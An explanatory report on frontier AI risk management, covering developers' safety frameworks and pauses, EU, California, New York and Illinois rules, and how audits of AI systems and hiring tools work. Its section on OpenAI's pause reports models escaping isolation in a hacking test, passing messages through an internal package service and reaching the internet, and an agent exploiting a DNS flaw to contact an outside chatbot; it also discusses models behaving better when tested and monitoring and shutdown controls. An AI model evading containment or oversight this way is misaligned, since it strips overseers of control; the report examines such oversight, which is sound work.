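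Developers have reason to prepare early because forecasts are weak. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that developers should do risk work before the final training run to reduce the burden later. If a company decides in advance which safeguard each test result would require, it can build the safeguard while the model trains. Otherwise, it may not start until the model is finished and customers are impatient for it.

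*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. A model may be able to attack a computer network before its developers have finished teaching it to refuse, which is why tests during training matter.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls for different safeguards during research, staff use and release. Because OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment alone during research, it isolates the models and monitors them. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, a sandbox limits which files and tools a model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole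 group of computers off from the internet.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI strengthened this isolation after an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. It wrote files to an internal service for software packages, which the agents then used to exchange messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The same service gave them a route to the internet.

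On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that another model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

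A second failure followed on 20 September. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent found a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Stopping the job took another two and a half hours.

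OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it investigated the cause, added blocks to two independent layers of the network, and published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

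By November, OpenAI had a central system, called Control Room, for stopping research jobs. It blocks a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models in research stops too. The company also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolation, and any detected contact with the internet now stops a job automatically. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted several layers of isolation cannot guarantee that a more capable model won't get out.

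The September case is fairly good evidence for continuous monitoring. OpenAI found the problem quickly, before the model reached customers, and gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable models to fix it. The case is weaker evidence for capability thresholds, because a security alarm triggered the pause. It also shows how hard it is to isolate models, since they had found a second way out less than three months after the first. OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were good enough to resume work.

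Anthropic took a different view in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as its safeguards held. The 20% figure helps show why companies might hesitate, since monitoring on that scale takes computing power they could use for training or customers.

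### Letting staff use the model

Employees usually get to use a model before customers do. This can be risky because the model may no longer be isolated as it was during research. At OpenAI, it can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack, the company's source code and its infrastructure. A model that tried to leak confidential files would have a much better opportunity there than in a customer's chat window.

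Before giving staff access to a model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and replays past programming jobs to see how it behaves. OpenAI also tests whether humans and other models can monitor the model effectively. A model that writes down a plan to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that does not, but written reasoning can mislead, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. Once staff have access, the company monitors all the model's work and applies the same filters against biological and cyber misuse that it uses for the public.

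Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. If it finds that a model its staff already use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders may therefore learn of these risks weeks after employees start using the model. Publishing before internal use would be safer but might reveal an unreleased product to competitors.

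### Safety cases and the decision to release

A growing number of developers use safety cases to decide whether to release a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Test scores alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to explain why they mean that the model is safe.

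Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the latter claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Later claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if misalignment existed anyway.

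This format lets critics challenge a particular step. Using several lines of evidence also protects against an error in one of them, but less so if they share a weakness. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better during tests, several reassuring findings could be wrong at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that they change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes, but Claude's review is questionable evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

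Google DeepMind already makes a safety case a condition of broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because unexpected behaviour at each new level of ability makes them harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. That caution seems right, since nobody has a theory for predicting what a language model will do that is comparable to the one engineers use to calculate how much load a wing will bear.

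At all three companies, the people who approve a model's release work for the company that will profit from it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board. If the case for release depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors. This exception is sensible because a company could otherwise use its rivals' carelessness to excuse its own risky releases.

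On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### What the tests can miss

Testers can miss a dangerous ability even when the model is not hiding it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who make 100 independent attempts have a 37% chance of seeing no success, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. An attacker who automates 1,000 attempts is almost certain to get at least one success, but still has to recognise it among the failures.

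Testers try to reduce this gap through elicitation, getting the best performance a model can give. They may let it reason step by step or keep the best of many answers. Anthropic found in a 2024 review that some of its tests had left out these basic techniques. The company disclosed the problem and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared 12 companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that only seven addressed elicitation.

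The companies' main answer is to combine tests with other protections. OpenAI's four layers of protection are alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. If a test misses an ability, a filter or an investigator may still prevent the harm. This works for misuse that resembles what the company already looks for, but it is less reassuring for an ability nobody thought to test, because the filters probably don't cover it either.

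### Monitoring and reassessment

After release, OpenAI looks for misuse using AI agents and human investigators, who can connect evidence from several accounts. It also reviews warnings from when staff were using the model for signs that the underlying model behaves in ways the company did not expect. If a safeguard fails, the company investigates even if nobody was harmed, and any employee can propose that it disclose the incident. If people disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

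A model's abilities can also grow after its first assessment. Further training can improve it, and a new tool can let it do something it could previously only describe. Google DeepMind repeats its assessment when such a change makes a meaningful difference, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a change, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. In each report, the company must also explain whether its safeguards have changed since the last one and whether past decisions to let staff use a model still look reasonable.

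Anthropic once tested its models every three months and, by its own account, missed a deadline by three days. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one produced rushed work. The argument is plausible, but models can improve a lot in six months, so the extra analyses of much more capable models are important.

### The promise to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The company removed this unconditional commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research institute in Oxford, compares the new version with the original, which would have required the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time.

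Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it can do at least as well. It may pause in other cases too, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

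Anthropic's reason is that overall danger depends on all developers. It argues that if it stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind also argues that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

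The argument makes sense for a company that is safer than its rivals, but every company can believe that about itself. The conditions for a binding delay are also unlikely to arise in a close race, where a clear lead is rare and evidence about competitors is poor. The old promise gave outsiders a simple way to tell whether Anthropic had broken it, though it may have been unrealistic. Under the new one, outsiders mostly have to read the company's explanations. GovAI is also concerned that the new system depends heavily on self-reporting.

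In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers a partial answer by calling for legislation that would bind all developers, including mandatory risk assessments and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If no company can stop alone, a common rule is the obvious remedy, though the companies asking for such a rule have more influence over it before it is adopted.

### The EU's code of practice

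The EU has gone further than most governments in turning these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter covers four risks in every case: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks.

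A company that signs the chapter writes a framework, analyses each risk and defines measurable levels at which the risk becomes unacceptable. It must include a safety margin in case its tests are wrong. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it. These steps resemble those in Article 9.

Before release, the company normally sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, it must consider at least every six months whether the report needs updating. It must also review the framework at least once a year. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has adopted both intervals.

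Signatories must report serious incidents too. They have two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. The first report can be incomplete, and signatories follow it with updates.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still show the AI Office that it complies with the Act by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the AI Office a power that no trust or advisory group inside a company has. But under the code, as under Article 9, the developer proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable.

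### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

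SB 53 is better at making developers follow their own frameworks than at making those frameworks strict, because it does not set the risk thresholds. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines under the act reach $1 million for a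 first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has added a requirement that developers commission independent audits.

These laws may not require developers to report incidents like OpenAI's. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The question that the agent sent to a chatbot in September hurt nobody and may not have involved deception, so OpenAI could probably argue that it had no duty to report it. The public knows about the escape largely because OpenAI chose to disclose it. It is also uncertain whether European rules cover models in research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and SB 53, applies to models it has released and only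 "in some cases" to internal ones.

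## How is such a framework audited?

Readers of OpenAI's account of the escape had to trust the company's claims about the repairs. An audit lets someone else check such claims against evidence. How far the result can be trusted depends on who did the audit and what they examined.

### What an auditor can check

The text of a framework or policy is the easiest part to audit, because an auditor can compare it with the law or with other developers' promises without visiting the company. The auditor can find weak or missing promises this way, but can't tell whether the company keeps the ones it has made.

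To check whether a company follows its framework, an auditor has to compare the text with what the company does. If the framework requires biology tests before every release, the auditor can ask for the test reports and check their dates against the release dates. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews like this from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks.

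The hardest question for an auditor is whether the system is safe enough, because answering it takes new tests and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The answer can be no even when a firm follows its own rules. A hiring firm that set its fairness floor at 0.70, for example, could always meet that floor and still sell a tool that treats applicants badly.

### Who does the checking

An internal team can usually read more documents than an outsider and can examine a system before release, when changes are easiest to make. But its members work for the company they are auditing, and criticising a colleague's product could hurt their careers.

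A paid outside firm is more independent of the developer, but can see only what its contract allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that AI developers usually negotiate these contracts individually and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the audit.

Regulators can demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. The EU's AI Office, for example, can order access to a system, but it still needs staff who can interpret what they find. For most high-risk systems, regulators get involved only after the product is on sale.

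Independent researchers who have no privileged access can publish without anyone's permission. The Reuters reporters needed only accounts to upload their own photographs to Grok and show that it undressed people on request. They could not show whether xAI's staff had tested for this before the launch. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally.

### An internal audit in five stages

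*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an audit procedure for internal teams. One of its invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. They write an ethical review and an assessment of its social effects.
2. **Mapping.** They identify and interview the people building it, and begin a list of ways it could fail. The booth may not work for autistic people, or for people whose culture treats photographs as a serious occasion.
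3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that should already exist, including a description of the training data and a "model card" that states the model's intended use and performance. For the booth, the data description shows that nearly 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rank each failure by its likelihood and severity.
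5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces or leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

The same procedure can end a project. In another hypothetical case, a client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Raji and colleagues suggest that the company might delay or cancel this product, advice that would come too late if the audit began after the sale.

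The procedure does not specify how equally a system must perform across groups. Raji and colleagues call for thresholds like those in safety engineering and accept that internal audits are only one part of a broader system of checks.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, the provider audits itself. *Article 43* requires "internal control" for every listed area except biometrics, so it applies to the hiring tool and to systems for credit, education and border control.

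Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three steps. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and verifies that the design process and post-market monitoring match the documentation.

Biometric systems face stricter rules. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where these are available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. Because most of the standards are still missing, a firm that sells software to detect anger in callers' voices may need a notified body when the duties begin in December 2027. If a biometric system that needs this outside assessment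 is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment for that product. The European Union's 2026 omnibus lets notified bodies that assess such products also assess the AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties for these products begin. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

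The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other listed uses without a new law from Parliament. It must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Certification is voluntary. The certifier first reads the organisation's documents to see whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to check that staff follow the documented procedures. If the organisation corrects any serious failures, it receives a three-year certificate, with a smaller audit each year.

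ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certifiers by adding AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certification bodies (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. An auditor who normally inspects factories could confirm that a manager had signed the hiring tool's risk assessment, but might not notice that the assessment left out applicants with foreign diplomas.

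A certificate shows that an organisation has a working management system, not that a particular model is safe. It may also cover only part of a company, so a customer should check its stated scope.

### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised outside reviews of their compliance with their safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues describe the choices a company has to make about such a review: who does it, what the reviewers may see, how they measure compliance, what the company publishes, what happens if the company fails, and how often to repeat the review.

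A reviewer can audit the framework better by first translating each promise into controls, because many of its sentences are too general to check. "We protect our model weights" might become a list of everyone with access, a log of every copy, and a rule that departing employees lose access the same day. The reviewer can then pick 20 former employees and look up when their access ended.

In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts and similar documents, and the company announces only that a review took place. The most thorough review adds specialists, staff interviews, internal records and access to technical systems. The company repeats it every year, publishes a summary, and delays certain work until it complies in the most important areas.

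The cheapest audit might help a board of directors, but it is nearly useless to the public, because a company that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed. Any serious audit takes staff time, though it may also reveal problems that employees have not told their managers about.

### How much assurance?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so readers can tell a brief check from a deep investigation. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

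| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The model without safeguards; samples of training data and logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
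| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; safety-related messages; any relevant employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware tests; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

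In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI and would gain business from more auditing, but they admit the scheme's limits at each level, which makes it more credible.

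A level 1 audit can describe one product accurately but still give a misleading picture of the company. For example, an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public models would probably have missed the research model behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Findings can also become outdated quickly, for instance when a developer gives a chatbot a new tool the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

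### Auditing a ban on tracking people

Suppose an auditor has to check one clause in a developer's usage policy, a ban on tracking people without their consent. Anthropic and Google both have such a ban. A man who uses a chatbot to find out where his former partner lives clearly breaks it. It is harder to say whether the ban covers a reporter who follows a minister's official plane or a mother who wants to see where her 15-year-old is.

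The auditor first asks how the developer's staff decide such cases, then requests evidence and sets the criteria for failure before seeing any of it.

| Evidence | What the auditor checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and internal guidance | Whether reviewers apply the published rule | The guidance lets employers secretly follow their staff |
| Training data decisions | Which tracking requests the model learned to refuse, and who chose them | Nobody can show that training covered tracking |
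| Classifier tests | Whether the results apply to the current product | The last test came before the model could search the web |
| Sampled cases | Whether staff handled flagged conversations correctly | Staff mishandled two or more of 93 cases |
| Appeals | Whether someone new reviewed the ban and any proof of consent | The reviewer who closed the account also rejected the appeal |
| Incident log | How the company responded to complaints from people whom users had tracked | Staff closed a complaint without investigating it |

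The sample size of 93 depends on how much error the auditor will tolerate. If staff mishandled 5% of all flagged cases, a random sample of 60 would contain no mistakes only 4.6% of the time, because 0.95^60 is about 0.046. A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. An auditor who wants to allow one mistake needs a sample of 93 for about the same confidence. The auditor must choose the size in advance, because adding 33 cases after finding a mistake in the first 60 gives the company a second chance to pass.

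The auditor cannot use flagged cases to find tracking that the developer missed, so the auditor also tests the live product. Testers open ordinary accounts that the developer cannot recognise as test accounts. They then ask the model to work out where volunteers who have agreed to be looked for live and when they leave home. The testers pretend that the volunteers have not consented.

In 100 attempts to track a person, the testers state their purpose openly. In another 100, they split the task into innocent-looking questions, such as which café appears in a photo or when a running club meets. They also make 200 legitimate requests, such as for help finding a missing hiker. The developer fails if more than 5% of the 200 tracking attempts succeed and it does not detect them within a week, or if it refuses more than 5% of the legitimate requests.

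Suppose two of the open attempts and 24 of the split ones succeed undetected. The developer fails, because 26 of the 200 attempts, or 13%, succeeded. If the auditor had instead planned 180 open attempts and 20 split ones, the same success rates would have produced about eight successes, or 4%, and the developer would have passed. The auditor should therefore set and report a separate limit for each kind of attempt.

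This developer might have clear guidance and no mishandled cases and still fail the live test. The auditor would then report that staff follow the procedure but that the procedure does not stop a patient stalker. More training for reviewers would not help much, but a classifier that looks across several conversations might.

An auditor can check whether the developer has a rule for handling users who falsely claim to have consent, and whether staff follow it, but no test can determine what the rule should be.

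### Illinois makes audits compulsory

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers that exceed the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California to hire an outside auditor every year. A company that exceeds the thresholds later has 90 days before this duty begins. California and New York do not require independent audits of frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

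The auditor checks whether the developer has published the required safety framework and follows it, and whether it meets related duties such as reporting on new models. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of its public documents. In the report, the auditor describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls, explains the audit methods and discloses conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

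This is mainly a compliance audit, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The law also leaves important terms undefined. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are established for financial accounts but not for frontier AI. They must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the law does not specify how many missed tests that allows. It sets no minimum level of assurance, and it bars a "financial interest" between the auditor and the developer without specifying whether shares held through an index fund count.

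The law also leaves unclear how much of the report the state itself may read. It gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions", but another provision protects unredacted copies in their possession from public records requests, which implies that they may sometimes obtain one.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces the same maximum fines as in New York. A level 2 audit might cost as much as the $1 million fine for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for more than a brief check. Customers and insurers may care more about how thorough the audit is.

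### Independence

SB 315 prohibits tying an auditor's pay to the result, but an auditor who wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want to find ways to pay auditors without depending directly on the client.

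An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports changing who pays auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, central payment may not explain all of the improvement.

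Independence is harder to maintain in frontier AI because auditors have so few potential clients. Rules in other fields treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat to the firm's independence, but an auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Many qualified people also own shares in AI developers or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent former employees do narrow technical work under someone else's supervision.

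### Confidentiality

Developers have good reason to worry about what auditors might leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors read documents on site, logging every file they open and splitting sensitive work among several people. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass. Secure computing environments can protect both sides. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

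Such precautions can also obstruct the audit. SB 315 lets developers restrict note-taking, but an auditor without notes will struggle to show how they reached their findings. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### Agreeing on what counts as a pass

The tracking example shows how much an audit depends on the criteria the auditor chooses. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing common criteria from laws, standards and companies' own promises, and recording the tests and pass marks before the audit begins. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation, modeled on the board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies.

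Fixed criteria could quickly become outdated, and developers could learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own methods and follow up unexpected problems, though this makes results harder to compare. A sensible start would be to standardise what every report must disclose, including the model version, the auditor's access and the pass marks, and leave the tests more flexible. Illinois requires auditors to disclose their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, but it has not assigned anyone to write the criteria. Unless someone writes them before 2028, the first auditors will have to set the pass marks for the companies that pay them.

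## What have audits and outside reviews found?

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, so there is already evidence of the effects of compulsory audits. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score or rank people for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, and they must post the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

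The auditor divides each racial or gender group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often, which gives the same kind of ratio that the software firm tested against its floor of 0.80. The law does not require auditors to look at age or disability. It also sets no floor, so an employer whose ratio is 0.60 may post that figure and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

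### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Eighteen employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) a notice. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, says in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

Some of the other 373 employers may have posted no audit because they don't use such software. Others may use it and have decided that the law doesn't apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide that its tool does none of these things, and need not publish that decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring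 Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion on this point "unfettered". The term "null compliance" refers to this situation, in which a missing audit may or may not be a breach.

The same discretion makes the posted audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not cover them, or stopped using the tool before they had to post anything. When an employer posts no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it evaded the law or dropped a biased tool, which would be a success for the law.

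Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is, because many applicants do not state their ethnicity. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 white applicants (40%) and 170 of 500 Black applicants (34%), which gives a ratio of 0.85. Another 300 applicants did not state their ethnicity. If 100 of them are white and 200 are Black, and the tool selected 20% of each group, the full rates are 38.2% (420 of 1,100) and 30% (210 of 700), and the ratio falls to 0.79. The auditor cannot know the true split but could report how far the ratio would fall under several plausible ones.

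### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

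The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department therefore missed nearly all the potential breaches that the auditors found. The audit is much weaker evidence of how many companies broke the law, because the breaches were only potential and one company could account for several.

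The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that hides its tool is therefore less likely to get caught than one that posts a defective audit. A simple remedy would be to require every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and to explain any exemption it claims. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of them. DCI performs bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

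### Grading the frontier developers

Frontier safety frameworks are easier to study because the companies publish them. Two groups of researchers have graded them systematically, in different ways.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their general safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 for 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence came from public sources, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral, a French developer, came last with 0.33.

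In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed only what companies promise in their frameworks. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they took from a model based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more checked the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

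| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, current harms | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | No published framework |
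| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No published framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No published framework |

Scores this low could mean that the standard is unrealistic, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. To find out how much is already feasible, they combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best is 75%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI developers could adopt them without inventing anything. The combined best for analysing and evaluating risk is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods yet.

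The 54% may be a little optimistic, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best commitment came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in capability. A company gives up little by making strong commitments if its models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold.

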